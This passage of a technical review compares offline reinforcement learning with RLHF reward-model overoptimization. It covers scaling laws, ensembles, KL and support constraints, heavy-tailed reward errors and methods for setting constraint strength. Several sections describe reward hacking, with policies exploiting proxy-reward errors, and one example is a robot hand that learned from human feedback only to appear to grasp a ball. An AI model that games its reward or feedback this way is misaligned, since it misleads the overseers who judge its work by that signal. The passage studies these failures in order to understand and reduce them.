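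They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With R as the gain in gold score, and a and b as fitted constants that differ between methods, the curves are

R = d(a − b·d) for the best of n samples, and

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 and later confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

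There was less overoptimization with larger proxy models and with proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, probably because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

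Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes of the gap between proxy and gold scores. One is noise. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variances. A response with a proxy score 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. Optimization achieves half the apparent gain, but it never does harm. The earlier example of ten equally good actions is similar, since choosing an overrated action does no harm until bootstrapping spreads the inflated value.

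The other cause is that the relation between proxy and quality changes outside the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to this cause, which is the counterpart of extrapolation error.

Later work explains part of the curve's shape. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed across responses with standard deviation σ, and a policy has a KL divergence of K from a base policy that knows nothing about them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that its gain in true reward is at most

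K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0.

The best choice of t gives a bound of σ√(2K), so even a perfect reward model could not produce gains that grow faster than the square root of the divergence K. Limited data also restricts the gain. With M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of M.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M. Over this 500-fold increase in M, √log M grows by only 40%. Log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. These experiments selected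 or reweighted samples from a fixed model. Nobody has yet checked the law with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The decline also appears when correctness can be measured without a gold model. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), choosing the highest-scoring of N responses under a reward model lowered accuracy at large N on two mathematics benchmarks and a test of general knowledge.

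Overoptimization does not require a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize text with DPO and two related methods, which learn directly from a fixed set of ranked pairs. As the KL divergence grew, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human ones more often at first, then less often. Many loosely constrained runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

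This setting is close to offline reinforcement learning because the learner never gets a judgment on anything it generates. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the danger with three responses, where the first two are compared twice and each wins once. With a uniform reference model, DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities the policy gives these two. A policy that gives each of them 50% minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each 0.1% and puts 99.8% on the third response, which nobody has judged. In their experiments with a small decision tree, all three training methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

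### Wrong estimates and wrong goals

Even when the reward is correct, a critic can make errors entirely because data is missing. In the Can task, enough records of the sideways swing would teach the critic that the swing misses the can. A reward model can still reward the wrong thing after training on unlimited comparisons, because people sometimes prefer behavior that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

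Their experiments exclude this problem because the gold model's score is the true reward by definition. A proxy's errors therefore come from limited data and capacity, much like a critic's, and the curves are better evidence about estimation error than about wrong goals. Real RLHF can suffer from both, as can offline reinforcement learning when the recorded reward only roughly reflects what someone wants.

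Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty serves different purposes in off-policy reinforcement learning and RLHF. In off-policy reinforcement learning, it keeps the policy where its advantage estimates are reliable. In RLHF, the algorithm samples fresh responses and can estimate advantages accurately, but the reward used to compute them is misspecified.

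The other large difference is that a critic bootstraps, meaning it trains on targets computed from its own estimates, so its mistakes can grow. A reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so a mistake about one response does not make it more wrong about others. This is why reward-model curves turn down gradually, while the offline Hopper agents' value estimates diverged. Among the offline methods, the one-step approach is closest to RLHF because its critic is also fixed before the policy changes.

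The KL figures also measure different things. Gao and colleagues measure divergence over a whole response, and it reached about 10 in their largest best-of-n experiment. For a robot arm, picking the best of ten actions at each of 209 steps allows a total divergence of up to 293. The amount of divergence that is safe for a language model is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for a robot arm.

### Ensembles, pessimism and constraints

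Ensembles work well for reward models as well as for critics. Offline reinforcement learning methods typically train a pair of critics, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to RLHF in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined the scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance.

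Suppose the five models give one response invented scores of 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another response 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The first response has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.5, because one model badly overrates it. The second response scores higher if we take the minimum, 0.4 against 0.1, or apply the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, which gives about 0.50 against 0.35.

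Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's kind of experiment with open models, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, they found no overoptimization when they used the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models or penalized variance among the scores. Using the mean score did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

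Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic ensemble rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles and constraints therefore work better together, which fits the finding that layer normalization lets Diff-QL use a weaker imitation term.

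An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members disagree. If all five models learned to reward the irrelevant feature in Gans's example, taking their minimum score would still rank the worst response first. Reward models trained on the same data are likely to share such errors, as are critics. In Fujimoto and colleagues' Hopper test, agreement among critics also failed to keep policies near the data. Too much pessimism is also harmful, and *Best-of-Tails* found that a rule between optimism and pessimism gave higher accuracy than either.

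Offline RL and RLHF use similar constraints, but these may help less in RLHF. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, although the penalized ones had higher proxy scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping is a poor substitute for a constraint when the critic bootstraps, because the actor's actions affect the critic's targets throughout training. ReBRAC, for example, failed on AntMaze without its actor penalty.

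Collecting new labels addresses the cause more directly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies which outputs to send for expensive evaluation so that a recalibrated reward gives the best final model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of repeatedly collecting feedback and retraining the reward model. When a total distance d is divided into k equal rounds, their reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional gain of b·d·log k, provided that the coefficients a and b stay constant and distances add up across rounds. For a critic, collecting new labels means letting the robot act, which a strictly offline learner can't do.

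### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

A KL constraint protects against errors only if extreme errors are rare enough. Kwa and colleagues analyze a proxy reward equal to true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

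The construction takes the outputs with rewards above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs are worth at least t each, so they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence this costs is roughly

(c/t) log(c/(t·P(reward > t))),

which goes to zero as t grows, because the logarithm of a heavy tail's probability falls more slowly than t rises.

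Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and a policy is changed to produce outputs with rewards above t with probability 10/t. At t = 1,000, the policy produces these extreme outputs 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. The average reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55. The policy behaves normally at least 99% of the time, so its true utility hardly changes despite the large increase in proxy reward.

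Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the rewards mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for adversarial inputs and found no extreme rewards. Using the best input 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

Light tails are not enough to prevent overoptimization, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens if errors and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound. Gao's curves fall, so at least one of these conditions must not hold in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it is independence. Gans's example supports that suspicion. All its rewards lie between 0.48 and 0.64, so there is no tail, but the reward model overrates the worst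 response and underrates the best.

Limiting probability ratios provides some protection that a KL penalty doesn't. The policy in the example makes extreme outputs ten million times as likely, whereas picking the best of ten samples can make no output more than ten times as likely. This protection disappears when the number of samples is very large. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, selecting only outputs that score above a threshold eventually gives no more true utility than the base policy as the threshold rises.

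They also suggest bounding the reward, which may work for critics too. Returns in Can lie between 0 and 1, so clipping the critic's values to that range removes the tail without excluding any possible return. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the data could then raise its average estimated value by at most √(K/2). The critic could still rank actions wrongly within the range. Where large rewards or losses are real, clipping also changes the goal. If a stock-trading program's profits were clipped, for example, all losses beyond the limit would count the same.

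### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that an offline learner with a bad reward often does not end up with a bad policy, contrary to what the analogy suggests. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including IQL and CQL. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on these altered rewards often hopped better than the policy that collected the data and its clone, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward.

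Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner treats leaving the data as a bad outcome. If all rewards are zero, it has nothing else to optimize, so it looks for behavior that can continue for a long time without leaving the data. Recordings of Hopper stop when the robot falls, and the longer ones are mostly better, so staying within the data for long means staying upright and moving forward. Behavior cloning, by contrast, copies each action separately, including actions that soon lead to a fall.

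When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d fell. This probably helped, because with those transitions present, a critic would learn a definite value for falling, and under negated rewards falling could look better than continuing to hop.

The effect disappeared when the data did not favor good behavior. Every HalfCheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps regardless of quality, and agents trained on this data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. On Hopper and Walker2d data from many different policies, agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true reward. The algorithm also mattered, as CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on Walker2d.

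Li and colleagues prove a version of this result for sufficiently pessimistic algorithms. Training on the wrong reward does little harm if every policy that stays within the data and does well on that reward is also nearly optimal for the true one. For example, if every demonstration of the Can task ended in success, a learner given a negated reward could stay within the data only by following routes that put the can in the right bin.

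A behavior constraint can thus carry information about the goal as well as limit estimation errors. Demonstrations by people trying to do the task are a favorable case. A language model's reference policy is probably less favorable, because it gives some probability to almost any text, including many bad responses. If the data favor unwanted behavior, the constraint can preserve that behavior even when the reward is correct.

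This makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a good result on Hopper may depend little on the reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to separate the two effects.

### Does conservative offline training worsen later reward hacking?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a tighter constraint during offline training can make overoptimization worse when the model later trains online. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a larger β tightens the constraint. They then trained each version on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models as the reward, and tracked the share of correct answers.

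To measure damage, they divide the proxy reward and the true accuracy each by its size at the start of online training, then subtract the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. They add up this gap over the run, counting only the periods when it is positive. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β reduces the variety of the model's responses, that this pushes the responses away from the reward models' training data, and that the reward models' errors are easy to exploit there. Their own measurements contradict the second claim, since the average distance from the training data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest β to 0.163 at the highest. They acknowledge in the abstract and results that the responses moved closer, but they still write in the conclusion that the responses moved out of the distribution.

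The first step has little support either. Entropy, the paper's measure of variety, stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. The paper states that entropy cannot rise with β, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite. The formula for π also suggests the opposite, at least with a uniform reference model, since a larger β flattens the exponential weights.

Disagreement among the reward models increased with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. But most of that increase came between the first two settings, while most of the added damage came between the last two.

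The damage measure is doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting sizes, and the damage total excludes those periods. At the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by the starting accuracy, which was at or near zero. There are also only three settings, and three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six.

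Finally, Sahoo and colleagues use β to set the strength of both the offline constraint and the online penalty, so we can't tell from the experiment which phase caused the difference. Testing the claim would require varying the offline constraint while holding the online penalty fixed.

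## How strong the constraint should be

Every method described so far has a setting that controls how closely the policy must follow the data. The policy repeats the demonstrators' poor choices if the constraint is too tight, and favors actions that the critic wrongly rates highly if it is too loose. An example with invented numbers can show both problems in a single decision.

Suppose the demonstrators take a worthless action 90% of the time and an action worth 1 the other 10%, and the critic has both values right. A density constraint KL(π‖π_b) ≤ ε limits the probability p of the good action by

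p log(p/0.1) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.9) ≤ ε.

A larger ε loosens the constraint:

| KL limit ε | Highest probability of the good action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 69% |
| log 10 ≈ 2.3 | 100% |

With a limit of 0.1, the policy still takes the worthless action about three times in four. A support constraint lets it take the good action every time, because that action makes up a tenth of the data and so is clearly within the support.

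In the next example, the attractive action is rare. Of 1,000 records in this state, 999 show a common action that always gives a reward of 0.5. The other shows an action that gives a reward of 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true value is 0.2. If that one attempt happened to succeed, the critic values the rare action at 1. A support constraint that requires only one record then lets the policy take the rare action every time, for an average reward of 0.2. The KL limit of 0.1 holds the action's probability to 3.7%, so the average reward is still 0.49.

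### The case for a support constraint

Kumar and colleagues, who introduced BEAR, argue that density constraints are needlessly restrictive. If the behavior policy is close to uniform, a policy that must match its probabilities will act almost at random, even when the data are good enough to learn from. They illustrate this with a small grid in which the goal is at the bottom left but the behavior policy mostly heads to the bottom right, with a little random exploration. Unconstrained Q-learning spreads large errors from rarely visited squares to common ones. Evaluating only the behavior policy spreads less error but leads to the wrong corner. Allowing any action that is common enough in the data confines most of the error and still leaves a route to the goal.

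Their analysis expresses this trade-off as a bound. If Π is the set of policies that the constraint allows, the learned policy eventually falls short of the optimal one by at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C(Π)δ + ((1 − γ)/γ)α(Π)].

Here δ is the critic's error in one round of backups, averaged over the data and taken for the worst case among the allowed policies. C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the recorded states, and α(Π) measures the value lost by excluding the optimal policy. Loosening the constraint raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π). The bound is too loose to use for choosing the constraint's strength. At γ = 0.99, an error of δ = 0.001 adds 9.9 to the bound even when C(Π) is 1, and no return in the Can task exceeds 1.

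In the experiments, ordinary TD3 often learned well from random data, where all actions are equally well covered, but failed on near-optimal data. BCQ did the reverse, and BEAR did well on both. Replacing BEAR's MMD constraint with a KL divergence lowered scores on data from a mediocre policy, even after Kumar and colleagues tuned the KL version by hand. But the later BRAC study found no consistent advantage for either distance, so the benefit of MMD may depend on tuning and on the dataset.

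It is also doubtful that MMD enforces a support constraint. Kumar and colleagues rely on simulations in which MMD, estimated from a few samples, depends mainly on the range of actions and much less on their frequencies. This pattern does not hold in the two-action example. With a kernel that treats the two actions as unrelated, the MMD between the demonstrators and a policy that takes the good action with probability p is √2 × |p − 0.1|. BEAR's limit of 0.05 would let p rise only from 10% to 13.5%, which is tighter than the KL limit of 0.1.

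A support constraint on single actions also doesn't ensure that the data cover whole episodes. Suppose the best route requires, at three successive decisions, an action that demonstrators take 10% of the time. Each choice is well within the support, but only one demonstration in a thousand makes all three, so a set of 300 will probably contain no example of what happens next. Restricting actions can be too strict as well. Kumar and colleagues note that it can be more conservative than restricting which states the policy visits, especially when the data come from a mixture of policies.

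### Recorded actions and their neighborhoods

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it allows | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Policies with probabilities close to π_b | BRAC, TD3+BC, CQL | Preserves common bad actions |
| Support | Any action that π_b takes often enough | BCQ, BEAR | Needs an accurate model of π_b |
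| Sample | Only recorded actions in the critic's targets | IQL, one-step methods | Cannot find better actions nearby |
| Neighborhood | Actions close to a recorded one | ANQ | Needs a suitable radius |

The categories overlap in practice, since BCQ's finite number of proposals also acts as a density constraint.

Mao and colleagues argue that density constraints are restrictive by proving that a KL divergence of at most 2ε limits the gain over the behavior policy to 2R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 20,000R√ε. No policy can earn more than 100R in total, so the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below about 0.00005. The two-action example is better evidence that density constraints can be restrictive.

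Their own method, ANQ, trains a network to shift each recorded action in the direction that the critic prefers. The permitted distance is

ε exp(−αA(s,a)),

so a larger ε loosens the constraint, and poor actions get wider neighborhoods than good ones. At α = 1, the radii in the gripper example are 0.95ε for lowering the gripper and 1.35ε for closing the fingers early. ANQ doesn't enforce these radii exactly. It subtracts a penalty for each shift, with a weight λ that tightens the constraint as it grows. It then applies IQL's expectile loss to the shifted actions, and the final policy imitates them with advantage weights. Unlike BCQ, ANQ shifts recorded actions instead of generated ones, so it needs no model of the demonstrators.

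The shifts account for much of ANQ's performance. On 12 locomotion datasets, ANQ averaged 73.0, compared with 59.9 for IQL, which makes no shifts. With random shifts, the average was 54.7. ANQ's advantage over support constraints is less clear. On 15 locomotion datasets, ANQ averaged 79.6 and the best support method averaged 80.0. On AntMaze, ANQ scored 73.6 and the best support method scored 71.7.

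As Mao and colleagues loosened the constraint by varying λ, scores rose and then fell, as expected. The critic's estimates kept rising, and in some runs they diverged.

The theory behind neighborhoods is limited. One theorem shows that, with enough samples, the neighborhoods of recorded actions approximate the full support. The number of samples required grows as 1/(ε/2)^d, where ε is the neighborhood radius and d is the number of action dimensions. For the robot arm's seven-dimensional actions and a radius of 0.2, that factor is ten million for a single state, whereas a typical dataset has one action per state. Another result limits how much the critic's estimate can change between a recorded action and a nearby one, but it assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network and does not show that either estimate is correct.

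### What pessimism guarantees

Both versions of the opening example have 1,000 records, but the attractive action appears in 100 of them in the first version and in only one in the second. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes a method that uses this difference in evidence. The method estimates the value of each action, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and chooses the action with the highest result.

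For a single decision, the guarantee takes one line. Suppose the estimate Q̂ is within Γ(a) of the true value Q for every action a, and the method chooses the action â that maximizes Q̂ − Γ. Then, for any other action a,

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q(a) − 2Γ(a).

The chosen action is therefore at most 2Γ(a) worse than a, however poorly the data cover the other actions. The size of Γ(a) depends on how well the data cover a.

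A natural penalty is Γ = 1/√n, where n is the number of records for an action. In the first case, the good action gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the worthless one gets −0.03, so the method always takes the good action. In the second case, the lucky action gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the common one gets 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47, so the method takes the common one. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty of this form for finite tables of states and actions, multiplying 1/√n by the episode length and a logarithmic factor that makes the penalties large enough for every state and action at once. An action with no records gets the same penalty as one with a single record.

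Jin and colleagues extend the argument to whole episodes. They divide a greedy learner's loss into two main parts. The first, which they call spurious correlation, arises because the learner chooses actions using the same errors that make some of them look good. The second is uncertainty about the optimal policy itself. Pessimism removes the first part, and the remaining loss is at most

2 Σ_h E_{π*}[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)],

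where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and the average is over the states and actions that the optimal policy π* would visit. The data need to cover only that policy well. They need not cover every state and action, and the learned policy need not resemble π_b.

Behavior constraints are based on how often an action occurs, which is a rough measure of how well the data reveal its value. Suppose the dataset in the second case grows from 1,000 records to a million. The rare action still makes up 0.1% of the data, but that is now 1,000 records, enough to estimate its value well. A fixed KL limit of 0.1 would still prevent the policy from choosing it more than 3.7% of the time, even if it were the best action. The right strength therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the demonstrators' habits, and a larger dataset can justify a looser constraint.

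### What no algorithm can do

No offline algorithm can guarantee a good policy unless the dataset covers at least one. Suppose every record shows an action with reward 0.5, and the only other action, which never appears, has a reward of either 1 or 0. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any algorithm must choose the unseen action with the same probability q in both. Its expected loss is 0.5(1 − q) if the unseen reward is 1 and 0.5q if it is 0. These sum to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, regardless of the network or constraint strength.

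Jin and colleagues prove a more general limit for linear environments, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Their method reaches the best possible accuracy in these environments, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode. If the data cover the optimal policy well enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes, so halving the loss takes four times as much data.

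These results do not carry over directly to the deep networks used in the rest of the field. In a linear environment, the penalty has an exact formula based on how much data lies in the direction of an action's features. That formula doesn't apply to a deep critic, which learns its own features as it trains. Disagreement among several critics is a common but imperfect substitute. Even a valid penalty may be too large to be useful. If each of the 209 steps in a typical Can demonstration had a penalty of 0.01, the bound would be 4.2.

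The theory supports the principle of trusting an estimate only as far as the evidence allows, but it does not determine which value of ε, α or λ to use with a neural network.

### How much the setting matters

In TD3+BC, the weight on the critic depends on a constant that is normally 2.5, and a larger constant loosens the constraint. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the actor's best action was 0.25 and the limit was 1, the optimum is a tenth of the constant. The optimum moves from 0.1 to 0.4 as the constant increases from 1 to 4, the range Fujimoto and Gu tested.

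Other tasks need values far outside that range. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the constant change during training. Starting from 2.5, it settled near 0.1 on the Adroit hand tasks, whose expert data are narrow, and rose above 10 in the mazes, whose recordings are far from optimal. In the one-dimensional example, a constant of 0.1 would put the actor's best action at 0.01, and a constant above 10 would put it at the limit of 1.

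ReBRAC also depends heavily on per-dataset tuning. When Jing and colleagues used one configuration for every dataset, its performance dropped severely on some of them.

Relaxing the constraint after training can reduce the compute needed to find a good strength. The critic stays fixed while the actor continues to train with a weaker imitation term, so trying another strength doesn't require training a new critic. But the actor can still exploit the fixed critic's errors, so this approach needs its own stopping rule.

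### Setting the strength automatically

Jing and colleagues' method, ASPC, adds a trainable constraint strength to TD3+BC. It also uses a three-layer critic with layer normalization, because the original critic often became unstable as the strength changed. At regular intervals, training does the following:

1. The actor takes an ordinary TD3+BC step with the current strength.
2. An outer loss scores the updated actor. It combines TD3+BC's own objective with penalties on sudden changes in the average Q-value and in the imitation error.
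3. The method differentiates through the actor's step to find how the strength affected this loss, then adjusts the strength.

To see whether the adjustment itself helped, Jing and colleagues compared ASPC with three versions of TD3+BC that had the same improved critic. These are their average normalized scores, alongside those of ReBRAC tuned for each dataset. Maze2d is a simpler set of maze tasks than AntMaze.

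| Domain | Fixed at 2.5 | Fixed at ASPC's final value | Linear change to final value | ASPC | Tuned ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 70.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 82.1 | 81.2 |
| Maze2d | 61.9 | 133.2 | 103.3 | 147.2 | 96.7 |
| AntMaze | 28.7 | 64.1 | 56.3 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| Adroit | 49.9 | 49.1 | 47.6 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| All 39 datasets | 57.0 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 74.8 |

Most of the gain over the standard setting came from finding a better final value for the constraint strength, and adjusting the strength during training added another six points. The constraint usually stayed tight early on and loosened as the critic improved. Changing the strength steadily toward its final value did worse than using that value throughout, so gradual loosening is not enough by itself.

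ASPC used one configuration for all 39 datasets, which is an advantage when no test runs are available. But its lead over ReBRAC comes entirely from the three Maze2d datasets. On the other 36, ReBRAC averages about 72.9 and ASPC about 72.0. On the human demonstrations of pen twirling, ReBRAC leads 103.5 to 81.1.

In the conference version, which has the same title, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) report an average improvement of 35% over the baseline and further gains when they add ASPC to other algorithms. The 35% figure needs some caution because, in the 2025 preprint, three of the TD3+BC baseline's scores for Hopper reappear for Walker2d with identical standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

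The theoretical guarantee that each update improves the policy is also weaker than it sounds, because it assumes the critic's values are accurate, and this assumption fails in offline learning. A related bound assumes that every step improves the policy by at least a fixed amount, which cannot continue forever because returns are limited.

### Moving between kinds of constraint

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, adjust the kind of constraint as well as its strength. Their method, ACPO, aims at the policy

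π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s)^{λ/α} exp(Q(s,a)/α).

A larger λ tightens the constraint, while α controls how random the policy is. At λ = 0, the policy depends on π_b only through its support. At λ = α, the formula is the one AWR is based on. At much larger values of λ, the policy favors the demonstrators' most common actions, and the critic has almost no effect.

In the opening example with α = 0.5, the probability of the good action falls from 88% at λ = 0 to 45% at λ = 0.5 and 8% at λ = 1. The last figure is below the demonstrators' own 10%, so tight settings can make good but uncommon actions even rarer than cloning would. Loose settings can make rare actions too likely. At λ = 0, the lucky action with one record in a thousand would get a probability of 73%.

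ACPO adjusts λ to keep the average of log π_b(a|s) over the policy's actions above a threshold ε. In the experiments, λ often rose early in training and then fell, much like ASPC's early caution. ACPO averaged 89.2 on nine locomotion datasets, against 88.7 for the best competing method, but scored below two diffusion-based methods on AntMaze. The gain was larger on NeoRL2, a benchmark that imitates industrial and medical problems with limited data and delayed effects. ACPO averaged 73.2 over its seven datasets, compared with 64.1 for TD3+BC.

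The method is only partly automatic, because Han and colleagues set ε by hand for each environment. A larger ε tightens the constraint, and their values on D4RL range from −5.0 for Hopper to −0.2 for HalfCheetah and AntMaze. This threshold has no natural scale when actions are continuous, because doubling the numbers that represent a seven-dimensional action lowers its log-density by 7 log 2, about 4.9, without changing the movement.

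ACPO also needs a good estimate of π_b. On two Walker2d datasets, replacing a Gaussian model with a variational autoencoder clearly lowered performance. The autoencoder gave too much probability to actions that Han and colleagues had deliberately moved away from the data, which weakened the constraint where it mattered most.

### A different strength for each state

A single constraint strength is a compromise whenever data quality varies. Demonstrators may all act well at one point in a task, while most of them make the same mistake at another. A constraint tight enough for the first point preserves the mistake at the second.

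In *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, Luo, Xie and colleagues learn a separate constraint strength for each state and constrain the policy only toward high-quality recorded actions. Their approach works with both CQL and direct policy constraints, and they report significantly better results than earlier methods on D4RL, both offline and when training continues online. If a method like this uses a critic to identify good actions, the critic can overrate a recorded action that had a lucky outcome, which both draws the policy toward that action and lets the action pass the filter.

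Another option is to distinguish among actions outside the data. *Beyond Penalization*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), introduces DOSER, which trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions and another on the recorded states. If a model reconstructs a slightly noised input poorly, DOSER treats that input as unfamiliar. It then predicts where an unfamiliar action would lead, and suppresses the action if the result looks harmful or encourages it if the result looks promising. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report consistently better performance than earlier methods, especially on poor data.

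The weak point is the prediction. In the sideways-swing example, a model could detect that no demonstrator made that movement, but its prediction of where the can ends up would be a guess. Such guesses are reasonable when the environment's response changes smoothly near the recorded actions. When the data contain no relevant evidence, the two-worlds argument applies to DOSER as much as to any other method.

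### Choosing a setting without test runs

In supervised learning, a held-out part of the dataset usually shows which setting works best. Offline reinforcement learning has no equally reliable check, because the held-out records also come from the demonstrators and contain no outcomes for actions they avoided. Even for behavior cloning on robomimic, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was often much less successful than the best one. BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs, and Kumar and colleagues described finding a reliable stopping rule as an open problem.

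Test runs can show how strong the constraint should be, but they can take many hours on a real robot. Detecting the difference between a 50% and a 60% success rate takes about 385 trials per policy, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. If each trial lasts 209 steps of a twentieth of a second, that is 67 minutes of robot time per policy. The BRAC study compared 30 combinations of settings for each variant and robot. One such search on a real arm would take over 33 hours, not counting the time to reset the can. The highest measured score would also tend to overstate how well that policy performs. If all 30 settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will be about 6 points too high on average.

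Offline policy selection tries to rank trained policies using only the recorded data. Comparing the critics' estimates takes the least computation, but it favors loose constraints. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, estimates kept rising after actual performance had started to fall, so choosing the highest estimate would have selected one of the worst settings.

A better approach is fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new critic for each finished policy with the target r + γQ(s′,π(s′)). The policy no longer changes in response to that critic's errors, but the targets still depend on value estimates for actions missing from the data. The lucky record from the opening example would also inflate the new critic's estimates, to 1 for the loosely constrained policy and 0.52 for the tightly constrained one. Their true values are 0.20 and 0.49. Training the new critic on separate data would help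 only if those data contained other attempts at the rare action.

Importance sampling avoids bootstrapping. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by

Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_b(aₜ|sₜ),

which gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would be likely to produce. With the true π_b and adequate coverage, the average is correct, but it can be extremely noisy. Suppose a policy always takes the 10% action at three successive decisions. Only one episode in a thousand matches it, and that episode gets a weight of at least 1,000. With 300 demonstrations, there is a 74% chance that none match and the estimated return is zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is at least 3.3 times that episode's return.

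Pessimism can also help with selection. A learner can rank policies by a lower bound on their value. In the example above, the tightly constrained policy correctly ranks higher with a penalty of 1/√n. It is again difficult to find a valid penalty for a deep network.

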